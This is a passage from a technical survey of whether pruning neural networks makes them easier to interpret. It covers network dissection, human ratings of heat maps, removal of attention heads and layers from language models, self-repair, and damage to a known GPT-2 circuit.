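For each convolutional unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds only 0.5% of the time. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that level. The score for each concept is the area where the marked pixels and the labelled region overlap, divided by the area covered by either, over all the relevant images. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04, whereas Frankle and Bau required 0.05.

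Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, wheels cover 100 pixels, and the two regions share 10 pixels. Together they cover 190 pixels, so the ratio is 10/190, or 0.053. The unit counts as a wheel detector even though 90% of the pixels it marks are not part of a wheel.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, using units that people had already found interpretable. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few names for the simple patterns that early units detect. A unit scores badly if it responds to something that people would recognise but Broden doesn't include.

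In another experiment, they replaced the outputs of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those outputs. They chose mixtures that the next layer could undo exactly, so the network could still give the same answers. But the number of different concepts matched by individual units fell by 80%. The score therefore depends heavily on whether concepts line up with individual units, and two networks that behave identically can have very different scores.

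### ResNet-50 stayed as interpretable until it lost accuracy

Frankle and Bau considered three hypotheses about pruning. Hypothesis A is that pruning does not affect interpretability until accuracy drops. Hypothesis B, the original hope, is that pruning makes a network easier to understand. Hypothesis C is that pruning makes concepts harder to find.

They trained three ResNet-50 networks from different random weights on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then pruned each one with the lottery ticket procedure, removing 20% of the remaining weights per round and resetting the rest to their values from early in training. They used network dissection to count how many of the 2,048 units in the last group of layers matched a concept, and how many different concepts those units matched in total.

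In all three runs, both counts stayed roughly level until 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually declined. Accuracy followed a similar course, matching the original network's with 16.8% of the weights, dropping one percentage point below it with 10%, and falling more steeply after that. Frankle and Bau concluded from this evidence that weights unnecessary for accuracy were also unnecessary for interpretability, but that removing them did not make the network more interpretable.

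According to the paper's abstract, the networks kept the same number of interpretable units and concepts until more than 90% of the weights had been removed. The results indicate that the decline began earlier, when 83.2% had been removed and 16.8% remained. The body of the paper fits this gradual decline better, describing interpretability as something that "barely suffers" before 90%.

Individual units also changed more than the level totals show. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the original network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. So about 55% of the originally interpretable units still detected the same thing. Pruning may not have caused all of this change, because retraining from an early point could also move concepts between units. Frankle and Bau don't report a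 comparison with a full network retrained from the same early point without pruning.

Frankle and Bau had tested only one type of network and were cautious about how far their result extends. They had removed weights but left every unit in place, so the pruned network could still have as many interpretable units as the original. Removing whole filters might leave too few units to represent the same concepts. If those filters had never been necessary, the smaller network might instead keep the same number of interpretable units. They also thought that brief fine-tuning might preserve the original concepts better than their near-complete retraining.

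Even with no loss of accuracy, the pruned ResNet-50 still had about 4.3 million weights, far too many for a person to follow.

### Drawing the whole calculation

In a 2020 experiment, researchers pruned a network small enough to draw its entire calculation as a diagram. The network classified handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 32 units each. Before pruning, it had 26,432 weights and was at least 95% accurate. The lottery ticket procedure cut it to 539 weights, about 2% of the total, and its accuracy fell to 90.5%. The diagram of the pruned network had 963 nodes and 1,173 links, and the researchers still found it hard to learn anything from it.

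The experimenters made more progress when they left the first layer intact and pruned only the two later layers. The first layer held most of the weights, but each of its units adds up weighted pixels, so one small picture can show all of a unit's weights. They drew the first layer as a set of these pictures. The resulting network kept 95% of its weights and was right 93.5% of the time. They found its diagram much easier to follow than that of the network with 2% of its weights, so the number of weights was a poor guide to readability.

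The diagram let them trace how the network reached particular answers. Its score for the digit 2 was the same for every image, so it answered "2" only when every other digit scored lower. Ink in the middle of the image lowered the score for 0. One reader noticed that the network mostly recognised digits by ruling out the alternatives, and suggested that it relied on how the data set centres each digit, which affects how far a 1 or a 7 can extend towards the edge.

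Unlike the counts from network dissection, these observations describe steps in the calculation. But the approach didn't extend to convolutional networks, because they reuse each filter weight at every position in the image, and each use adds a link to the diagram. Even after the experimenters pruned a small convolutional network until its accuracy fell to 80%, the diagram for one digit had 1,659 nodes. They also didn't test whether people who saw the diagrams could predict the network's answers better than people who studied the unpruned network.

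### Asking people to judge heat maps

In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested whether people found a pruned network's decisions easier to understand. They took a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into ten categories and pruned its convolutional layers to compression rates of 2, 4, 8 and 32. A rate of 2 keeps half the weights in those layers, and a rate of 32 keeps about 3%. They fine-tuned each pruned network from its trained weights.

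They explained the network's decisions with Grad-CAM, a common way to make a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced a classification. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation map in the last convolutional layer by the average rate at which the category's score changes with that map, then adds the results and sets negative totals to zero. Areas with high totals raised the score for that category.

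The experiments collected 37,500 answers from online workers, five for each of 7,500 tasks. The abstract counts each answer as a task. In a preliminary study, workers saw two heat maps for the same image, one from the unpruned network and one from a pruned network, and chose the more reasonable one. Leaving out ties, 53.4% of answers favoured the pruned network over the unpruned one at a pruning rate of 2, and 47.1% did at a rate of 32.

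The next experiment compared rates of 1 (no pruning), 2, 4 and 8 with one another on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Merkle and colleagues averaged each network's ratings into an index. In the last experiment, workers saw only the 10% of pixels that the heat map ranked as most important and had to say what was in the picture.

| Compression rate | Weights left in the pruned layers | Preference index | Pictures identified correctly |
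|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −0.017 | 85.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.007 | 86.4% |
| 4 | 25% | −0.006 | 82.1% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.015 | 81.2% |
| 32 | 3% | not tested | 81.3% |

Merkle and colleagues described a rate of 2 as a "sweet spot", where the network was more accurate and its heat maps were better by both measures. But workers gave 2,500 answers at each rate, so the rise from 85.8% to 86.4% amounts to only 14 more correct answers. Their preferences were also slight, with no average difference above 0.03 on the five-point scale. Workers hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.086 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

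The drop at a rate of 4 is better evidence, since it amounts to 94 fewer correct answers than for the unpruned network. The change also varied by category, with correct identifications falling from 88% to 71.2% for parachutes and rising from 90% to 95.6% for dogs. A rate of 8 had the highest preference index but the lowest share of correct identifications.

A reasonable-looking heat map also may not be a good explanation. In one picture of a chainsaw, the unpruned network's map emphasised a person's pose and a tree, and only one of the five workers identified the object. If the network did rely on the pose and the tree, the map correctly explained a strange decision, yet it counted as a failure in the experiment. Pruning could improve the ratings by changing which parts of the image the network uses, without making its reasoning easier to follow.

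### Scoring units automatically

Collecting human ratings takes time, so researchers looked for ways to predict them. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) released a set of human judgments about individual units to help others build automated measures. It also reported no meaningful relation between how sparse a unit's activations are and how easily people can interpret it. This finding is about sparse activations, not removed weights, but it gives a reason to doubt that sparsity of any kind makes units easier to interpret.

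von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used an automated measure called the Mechanistic Interpretability Score. For each unit, it starts with example images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. It then takes new images and tests whether their visual similarity to the examples is enough to tell which will activate the unit strongly. A high score means that the unit responds to something visually consistent.

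They pruned GoogLeNet, another image classifier, by removing single weights, whole filters or the connections from selected inputs. The correlation between the share removed and the network's score was 0.092, which they considered insignificant. This appears to agree with Frankle and Bau.

But von Rad and Seuffert found reasons to doubt the score. Some networks they pruned without retraining still scored highly, even though they were right only 0.1% of the time, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. A unit that responds to red, for example, is easy to predict even if the network uses it badly. Scores were also unexpectedly low in the final layer. Each unit there stands for one category, so its example images should mostly show members of that category, which ought to make the unit easy to interpret. In three pruned networks, they found almost no correlation between how well the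 network recognised a category and the corresponding unit's score.

A score that stays high after a network stops working can't be expected to detect whether pruning has damaged the network's mechanism. The lack of a relation in GoogLeNet is therefore weaker evidence than the counts that stayed level in ResNet-50, where interpretability fell once accuracy did.

### Heat maps and concepts after light and heavy pruning

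In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) used the lottery ticket procedure to prune ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Its accuracy on ten categories of photographs stayed between 83% and 86% as they removed up to 70% of its weights. They made pixel-level heat maps using vanilla gradients, which measure how quickly the category's score changes with each pixel, and integrated gradients, which add up these rates along a path from a blank image to the real one.

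Pruning concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels, most strongly at about 10% pruning for vanilla gradients and 20% for integrated gradients. Suwal and colleagues also replaced the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how fast the network's accuracy dropped. A fast drop means that the network relies on those pixels. By this test, vanilla gradients worked best after 20% pruning, but integrated gradients improved most after 50% to 70%. In their abstract, Suwal and colleagues credit light to moderate pruning with better maps, but in this test that was true only of vanilla gradients.

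Suwal and colleagues also used an automated technique to group image patches that activate the network in similar ways, then inspected the groups for the parachute category. In the unpruned network, most groups showed brightly coloured canopies against the sky. These remained clear after 10% to 20% pruning. From 30% onwards, the groups increasingly included water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures, and by 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. This conflicts with Frankle and Bau, who saw no decline in interpretability until accuracy suffered. But Suwal and colleagues judged the groups by eye and for only one category, so the disagreement may come from the measure or the category they chose.

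Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of a heat map falls on the object that people have outlined in the image. This measure and accuracy improved together at 15% pruning in ResNet-18 and 25.8% in ResNet-50. They found no such point in ViT-B/32, a transformer-based image classifier. In the ResNets, the heat maps often stayed on the object or improved while accuracy fell, so a worse classifier could get a better heat-map score. In one example, increasingly heavy pruning changed ResNet-50's incorrect label for a picture of a tench, a type of fish, from sturgeon to chameleon and then to Komodo dragon, while the heat maps shifted towards the fish's scales and the pattern of a net.

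Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) found stronger changes when they pruned a ResNet that identifies birds, in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*. They fitted a simple model that predicts the species from named attributes, which it derives from the network's activations, and listed the three attributes with the most weight. For the white pelican, these were initially a dagger-shaped bill, a white upper tail and a multicoloured back. With 72.9% of the network's weights remaining, all three were yellow body parts. Because the bird is white, this change may reflect the fitted model as much as the network. Heat maps for heavily pruned networks also included more background. However, the network's accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48% when 28% of its weights remained. Frankle and Bau also saw concepts disappear when accuracy fell, so much of this result is compatible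 with theirs.

Training after pruning also affects the comparison. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) compared heat maps from full and pruned classifiers of chest X-rays and skin lesions. Magnitude pruning without retraining preserved the most important areas of the maps at low to moderate levels of pruning, but changed them abruptly at higher levels. The maps changed more gradually with SNIP, a method that uses gradients to choose which weights to remove, but those networks had the advantage of being trained after pruning. Khalid and colleagues traced the failures mainly to a collapse of the gradients that distinguish one category from another, while the units themselves remained active. A poor heat map after pruning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the units have stopped detecting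 what they did before.

### Why these tests can't tell whether a mechanism is readable

The results are most consistent for light pruning, which seldom does much harm. The point at which heavier pruning becomes harmful varies with what the researchers measured.

| Study | What it measured | Light pruning | Heavier pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Bau | Units that match labelled concepts | No clear change | Decline after about 83% |
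| Merkle and colleagues | People's use and ratings of heat maps | Tiny gain at 50% | Fewer correct identifications from 75%, mixed preferences |
| von Rad and Seuffert | Visual consistency of each unit | No clear relation | No clear relation |
| Suwal and colleagues | Pixel heat maps and groups of image patches | More concentrated maps, clear groups at 10–20% | Less coherent groups from 30%, but some better maps |
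| Cassano and colleagues | Heat that falls on the object | Gains at 15% and 25.8% in two ResNets | Depends on the type of network |

A mechanism is the series of steps from the pixels to the answer. To understand one, a person would have to know what the units respond to and how later units combine their outputs. Network dissection and the Mechanistic Interpretability Score concern only what individual units respond to. For example, if one unit detects wheels and another detects windows, neither score shows whether the network recognises a car by requiring both, accepting either, or using something else.

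Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced a network's classification, but not which features in those parts mattered. Two networks' heat maps could both highlight a dog's head even if one network relied on the texture of the fur and the other on the shape of the ears. People might rate the two maps as equally reasonable, although the networks would classify a shaved dog differently.

A direct test would ask people to study the pruned network and explain how it reaches its answers. They would then have to predict how the pruned network responds to new images, or to a change in one of its units, more accurately than people who had studied the unpruned network. Their explanation would also have to hold for the original network, which is doubtful if the pruned one relearned most of the task after pruning. None of these experiments with large classifiers included such a test.

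## Removing attention heads and layers from language models, 2019–2026

Attention heads are larger than single weights, and a person can partly see what they do. At each position in a text, a head divides its attention among other positions, and the shares show where it copies information from. In 2019 two teams found that they could remove many heads from transformers with little effect on quality, and one of them found that the heads it removed last had recognisable roles. This was the strongest early evidence that pruning could help explain how a network works.

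### Scoring heads by the effect of a mask

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, pruned two trained models. The first is a translation model with an encoder that processes the English sentence and a decoder that generates the French one. Each of its attention layers has 16 heads. The second is BERT, a language model with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related.

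Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) first switched off one head at a time in a translation model, using zero ablation. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, and the full model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and 4 of those changes were improvements. The largest loss from removing a single encoder head was 0.53 points. Most layers also worked with only one head. The clearest exception was the last layer in which the decoder reads the encoder's output, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 points.

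To decide which heads could go together, Michel and colleagues used a relative of Mozer and Smolensky's relevance. They multiplied the output of each head h by a mask value ξₕ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and measured how steeply the error L changes with the mask on each example x:

Iₕ = average over x of |∂L(x)/∂ξₕ|

One forward and one backward pass per example give this slope for every head. If turning a head down lowers the error by 1 on one sentence and raises it by 1 on another, the plain average is 0, which makes the head look useless. Averaging the absolute values gives 1.

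They then removed heads in order of increasing Iₕ, without retraining. The translation model could lose up to 20% of its heads and BERT up to 40% before quality fell noticeably. Removing more heads made it fall sharply. BERT could lose up to 60% on another task, judging the sentiment of sentences. Ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone took longer and gave worse results. Conmy and colleagues later used Iₕ as a baseline for finding circuits.

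Some heads became dispensable as training went on. Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning on a smaller German-to-English model after each pass through the training data. After the first two passes, the translation score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85% to 90% of its score.

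### The heads that survived longest

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked what the important heads do. They trained translation models with 48 encoder heads and looked for the heads' roles before pruning any. They counted a head as positional if its largest attention weight fell on a word at one fixed distance at least 90% of the time, in practice the previous or next word. They counted it as syntactic if it linked words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, clearly more often than always picking the most common distance for that relation would.

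In the model trained on film subtitles, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the fixed-distance rule. For nouns and their adjectives, the figures were 81% and 80%, so attention to grammar was almost impossible to distinguish from attention to the neighbouring word. One head in the first layer had a third role, picking out rare words. In subtitle sentences whose rarest word was not among the 500 most common, it attended most to that word 66% of the time.

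Voita and colleagues then pruned the encoder with learned gates. Each head's output is multiplied by a gate gᵢ, and training minimises

translation error + λ × Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

The second term is the expected number of open gates, and a larger λ closes more of them. During training, each gate is sampled from its own distribution over values from 0 to 1, which can put substantial probability on exactly 0 and exactly 1. This lets gradients adjust the probability that a head is on, even though the number of active heads has no useful gradient. In practice, nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed.

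An English-to-Russian translation model trained on news and similar text stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its original quality with 10 of its 48 encoder heads. A model trained on subtitles lost only 0.25 BLEU with 4 heads, which left at least two of its six encoder layers with no attention heads.

Voita and colleagues compared the heads that remained after pruning with the roles they had identified beforehand. In a subtitle model, pruning removed nearly two thirds of the heads, but the remaining 17 still covered every role. Specialised heads were pruned last. Since the pruning procedure had no information about roles, these results supported both the labels and the pruning.

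The pruned model is a less reliable guide to the original because the encoder's weights kept changing while the gates closed. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the encoder's work, but roles still moved between encoder heads. When few heads remained, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. Someone who studied only the smallest model could wrongly conclude that heads in the original combined the same roles. The labels also describe only where a head attends, not what information it copies or how the decoder uses that information.

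Retraining probably also explains much of why 79% of encoder heads were removed here, compared with 20% of all heads in Michel and colleagues' translation model, although the two teams used different models and pruned different sets of heads. A model pruned from 144 heads in total to 26 scored 28.90 BLEU, better than the 28.41 of a model trained with 26 heads from random weights. This fits Mozer and Smolensky's experience that pruning a larger network is a better way to get a small one.

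### BERT's surviving heads changed from run to run

If pruning finds the parts of a model that carry out a task, repeated runs should keep roughly the same parts. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) tested this on nine language tasks, including judging grammar and recognising paraphrases. For each task, they fine-tuned BERT five times, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer. They scored heads and MLP layers with Michel and colleagues' method, then removed the lowest-scoring ones for as long as the model kept at least 90% of the full model's performance.

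Agreement between the five runs on which heads survived was low, between 0.15 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was because most heads had low importance scores, so many different sets could be removed with about equal success.

Prasanna and colleagues also compared the surviving "good" subnetworks with random ones of the same size, and with "bad" ones made mostly of parts that pruning had removed. They reset each subnetwork to BERT's weights from before fine-tuning and retrained it on the task. The random subnetworks mostly did about as well as the good ones. The bad ones averaged 0.67 across the tasks, about the same as two older kinds of language model (0.66 and 0.68). Always guessing the most common answer gives 0.42. The parts that pruning removed could therefore still learn the task when the others were missing.

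A few heads survived in all five runs for a given task. Prasanna and colleagues sorted the heads' attention patterns into types and treated the number of heads with irregular patterns as an upper limit on how many could be following linguistic structure. Surviving every run had almost no correlation (0.015) with having an irregular pattern.

This seems to contradict Voita and colleagues, partly because the two groups disagreed about what counts as a role. Many of the heads that mattered in BERT attended to the previous or next word. Voita and colleagues counted such heads as specialised, whereas Prasanna and colleagues didn't consider the pattern linguistic and thought it seemed redundant for many heads to do this. The instability is harder to reconcile with the idea that pruning uncovers a fixed mechanism.

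A later theoretical paper, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), analyses a simplified attention model that has to detect a known number of hidden features. It suggests that a model with H heads and F features could lose about H − F heads without much harm, leaving roughly one per feature. Real language models have no list of features to match against their heads, so the result can't be used to identify which heads in BERT are spare.

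### Scoring layers by how little they change

By 2024, researchers were removing entire layers from models with billions of weights. In this work, a layer means an attention layer together with the MLP layer that follows it. If x is the residual stream entering a layer, the stream leaving it is x + f(x), where f(x) is what the layer adds. When f(x) is small compared with x, removing the layer barely changes the input to the next one.

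Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, measured this with a score they called Block Influence:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The method runs the model on sample text, computes the score for every layer, and deletes the layers with the lowest scores.

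Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, scored each block of n consecutive layers by the angle between the residual stream entering and leaving it, divided by π. They removed the block with the smallest angle, connected the layers on either side, and usually repaired the join with a little fine-tuning, which they called healing.

A layer can change the stream very little and still determine the model's answer. Suppose the stream at some position is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), giving (10, 1). The cosine similarity is 10/√101, or about 0.995, so the layer's influence on this input is only about 0.005. Its angular distance is about 0.03. Now suppose the model's final step gives the correct answer a score equal to the second number and gives a rival answer a fixed score of 0.5. The correct answer scores 0 without the layer and 1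 with it, so the model chooses correctly only when the layer is present. Averaging can also hide a layer's importance, because a layer that does something essential at one position in a hundred and almost nothing at the others has a low average score.

Both teams found that the deeper layers, except the last, generally change the stream least. Men and colleagues linked this to a common design in which each layer normalises its input before using it, and found that a layer's input and output were more similar in models with that design. *Write Back the Δ* (2026), reviewing later work, accepts that normalisation makes deeper layers contribute progressively less, but points out that a layer's output can be partly redundant even when the computation behind it is informative.

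### Which abilities disappeared

Gromov and colleagues pruned models with 32 to 80 layers and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models.

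Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations: either training makes poor use of the deeper layers, or the shallower layers play a critical role in storing knowledge. But removing layers steadily increased the model's error in predicting ordinary text, even after healing. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 got worse as soon as they removed any layers. It did not get worse on MMLU questions that it answered after writing out its reasoning, so producing a long text was not in itself the problem. They took this as initial evidence that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for knowledge.

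Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the weights without retraining. Their results show how much the choice of test matters.

| Benchmark | Llama-2 7B before | After | Llama-2 13B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.39 | 43.96 | 55.00 | 54.69 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 71.62 | 74.71 | 82.39 | 62.48 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 71.26 | 53.02 | 74.78 | 66.64 |
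| XSum (summarising news) | 19.40 | 0.67 | 23.45 | 17.59 |

The smaller model kept its exam score and completely lost its ability to write summaries, while the average over all 13 benchmarks still came to 86% of the original. The larger model could still summarise but lost 20 points on yes-or-no questions, where the smaller one had improved. A person who had tested only exam questions would have called the missing layers redundant in both models. (Men and colleagues' introduction gives a lower exam score of 52.2 for the pruned 13B model, which doesn't change the comparison.)

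Some of the apparent loss of mathematical reasoning in pruned models may be a loss of basic arithmetic. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested whether pruned models could produce the first token of the answer to a simple sum, which requires no chain of reasoning. Removing layers near the middle substantially reduced accuracy, and the losses corresponded to those on GSM8K.

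A pruned model can also score low on a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studied the removal of weights, rather than layers, from models that write long chains of reasoning. As sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, many more answers never ended, but the share that ended with a wrong answer hardly changed. Some models reached the correct answer and kept writing. Raising the length limit from about 16,000 tokens to 65,000 rescued at most three more answers in any setting. Pruning had mainly removed the models' ability to stop and left much of their ability to reason, though accuracy alone would suggest that they could no longer reason.

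Retraining changes which layers seem necessary. Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers, apart from the last one. Without retraining ("healing"), Llama-2 70B's accuracy quickly fell close to chance as layers were removed. With healing, the model did almost as well as when they had chosen the layers by angle. Healing made the same layers dispensable, although their role in the original model hadn't changed. Whether a layer can be removed therefore depends on the remaining layers, the amount of retraining and the chosen benchmark, so removing it successfully doesn't show what it was doing.

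### Self-repair

The rest of a network may respond to a removal even without retraining. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a clear case in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about two people. One begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and the model adds the indirect object, "Mary". The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

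When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the circuit's preference for the correct name fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which normally contributed little, began copying the name instead. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the correct answer's score, a backup head adds 1.6 only when A is missing, and the rest of the network adds 1.0.

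| Removed | From A | From the backup | From the rest | Total | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | none |
| A | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Backup | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Removing A lowers the score by 0.4, a fifth of what A contributes in the intact network. Removing the backup has no effect, although the backup makes A look unimportant.

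When two heads are fully redundant, removing them one at a time can make both look unimportant. Suppose heads C and D each add 1.0 when both are present, but either one adds 2.0 when the other is missing. Removing just one leaves the total at 2.0, so each head scores zero when tested by itself. Testing every head once and deleting all those that score zero therefore removes both and loses the full 2.0. Retesting after each deletion keeps one of them, and which one depends on the order of testing. The remaining head then adds 2.0, twice what it added in the original network.

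Freezing the weights offers less protection than it seemed to against pruning changing how a network works. The surviving heads keep their original weights but may behave differently because their inputs have changed. The pruned network may be relying on backup heads that take over when other heads are removed.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how language models recall facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, but lower it less when an earlier layer is missing. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network during training.

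In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested how general self-repair is by ablating single heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overcompensating for the missing head. So no fixed correction can recover a head's original contribution from the effect of removing it.

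Two mechanisms can help compensate for a removed head without a dedicated backup head. First, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it scores the possible next tokens. Removing a head can make the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the correct answer. Second, a small number of neurons normally cancel part of what a head writes. When the head is removed, they have less to cancel, which offsets some of the loss.

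Pruning can also make a part more important by removing its substitutes. Prasanna and colleagues kept 22% of BERT's heads when they pruned only heads, but 49% when they also pruned MLP layers. They thought that losing MLP layers had forced the model to rely more on its heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites later work with learned gates to support the view that a head's effect can depend on context and on other heads.

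### Pruning GPT-2 and checking a known circuit

The indirect-object circuit is one of the few known mechanisms against which researchers can check a pruned model. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) made twelve pruned versions of GPT-2 Small without retraining any of them. Each version lost 30%, 50% or 70% of either its attention heads or its MLP neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random. The magnitude rule removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and the heads with the smallest query weights, which help determine where a head directs its attention.

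They tested each version on 300 sentences and counted an answer as correct if the model scored the indirect object above the repeated name. Because every head adds its output to the residual stream, they could also calculate how much the name movers' own output favoured the correct name. The table gives this as a percentage of the original contribution, and a negative figure means the name movers favoured the wrong name. The last two columns give accuracy at completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and perplexity on children's stories, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

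| Version | Correct name | Name movers' contribution | Correct year | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 100% | 94.0% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, by magnitude | 51.4% | 9.2% | 66.1% | 23.4 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | −8.9% | 49.9% | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, by magnitude | 17.7% | −30.8% | 0.2% | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons, at random | 35.6% | −8.5% | 33.8% | 102.1 |
| 50% of heads, by magnitude | 45.7% | 0% | 53.5% | 41.2 |

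Pruning heads by magnitude removed the mechanism itself, because the heads with small query weights included a disproportionate number of the circuit's output heads. Pruning 30% of the heads removed 10 of the 26 in the circuit. At 50%, the name movers and their backups contributed nothing, and the model chose between the two names at about chance.

Magnitude pruning of neurons left all 26 heads in place but made the model favor the wrong name. In the pruned model, one of the main name-mover heads gave 60% of its attention to the repeated name and 12% to the correct one. The head still copied a name, but the residual stream lacked information it needed to find the right one. Removing more neurons weakened the bias toward the wrong name, and with 70% removed, the model was right 42.2% of the time.

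Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest neurons, which they say carry information about names and their positions. But the procedure they describe removes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, so the explanation doesn't match the experiment. Magnitude pruning also ranked neurons across the whole model, whereas random pruning removed the same share from every layer, so magnitude pruning may have taken more neurons from a layer that the circuit depends on. There is some support for this in the error of a tool trained to reconstruct GPT-2's normal activations, which rose in an early layer from 0.44 to 155.87 after magnitude pruning, but only to 0.69 after random pruning.

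Completing years depends more on MLP layers. Pruning neurons by magnitude destroyed this ability almost completely, while pruning the same share of heads left two thirds of the answers correct. In some of the head-pruned versions, one head in the circuit for this task had a larger effect than in the original model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka interpret this as compensation for failing heads later in the model.

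They argue that output measures can miss damage to a mechanism. Their perplexity results support this, since the version with the most strongly reversed circuit predicted stories better than the version with 30% of its heads removed at random. But accuracy on the task did reveal the problem, because 17.7% is far below chance. All twelve versions were badly damaged, and none chose the correct name more than 51.4% of the time, so the study doesn't show what happens to the circuit in a pruned model that still does the task well. It covers one small model, one random seed and two circuits, and retraining might repair some of the damage.

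Even so, it shows how someone who studied only a pruned version could misunderstand the original GPT-2. In the version without half its heads, they would find no working name movers and might conclude that GPT-2 chooses names in some other way. In the version without 30% of its neurons, they would find name movers that copy the repeated name, the opposite of what those heads do in the original. They would not detect this change by checking that all 26 heads were still there.

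## Pruning for one behaviour at a time, 2020–2026

Pruning can remove far more of a network if the remainder has to do only one thing. From 2020 on, several groups shifted from asking how much a whole network could lose to asking how much of it a chosen behaviour needs. They usually froze the remaining weights. Conmy and colleagues argued that the narrower aim was more practical, because in 2023 it was still intractable to work out how a language model behaves on all its training data, though researchers had done this for a few small models. A clearly defined behaviour also makes the circuit easier to interpret than a mixture of several behaviours would.

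### Masks that reveal separate parts

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, asked whether a network uses the same weights whenever it does the same job. They trained a network, froze it, and picked a target task that was part of what it had learned. They then gave every weight an on/off switch with an adjustable score l. The switch is on with probability σ(l), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This probability starts at 0.9 for every weight.

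Training samples the switches, measures the error on the target task, and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores. The penalty pushes down the scores of weights that the task doesn't need. An on/off switch has no useful slope, so the method treats it as smooth when computing gradients. After training, the method keeps every weight whose switch is more likely to be on than off. Csordás and colleagues chose on/off switches because values in between would rescale the weights, which could change what the network computes.

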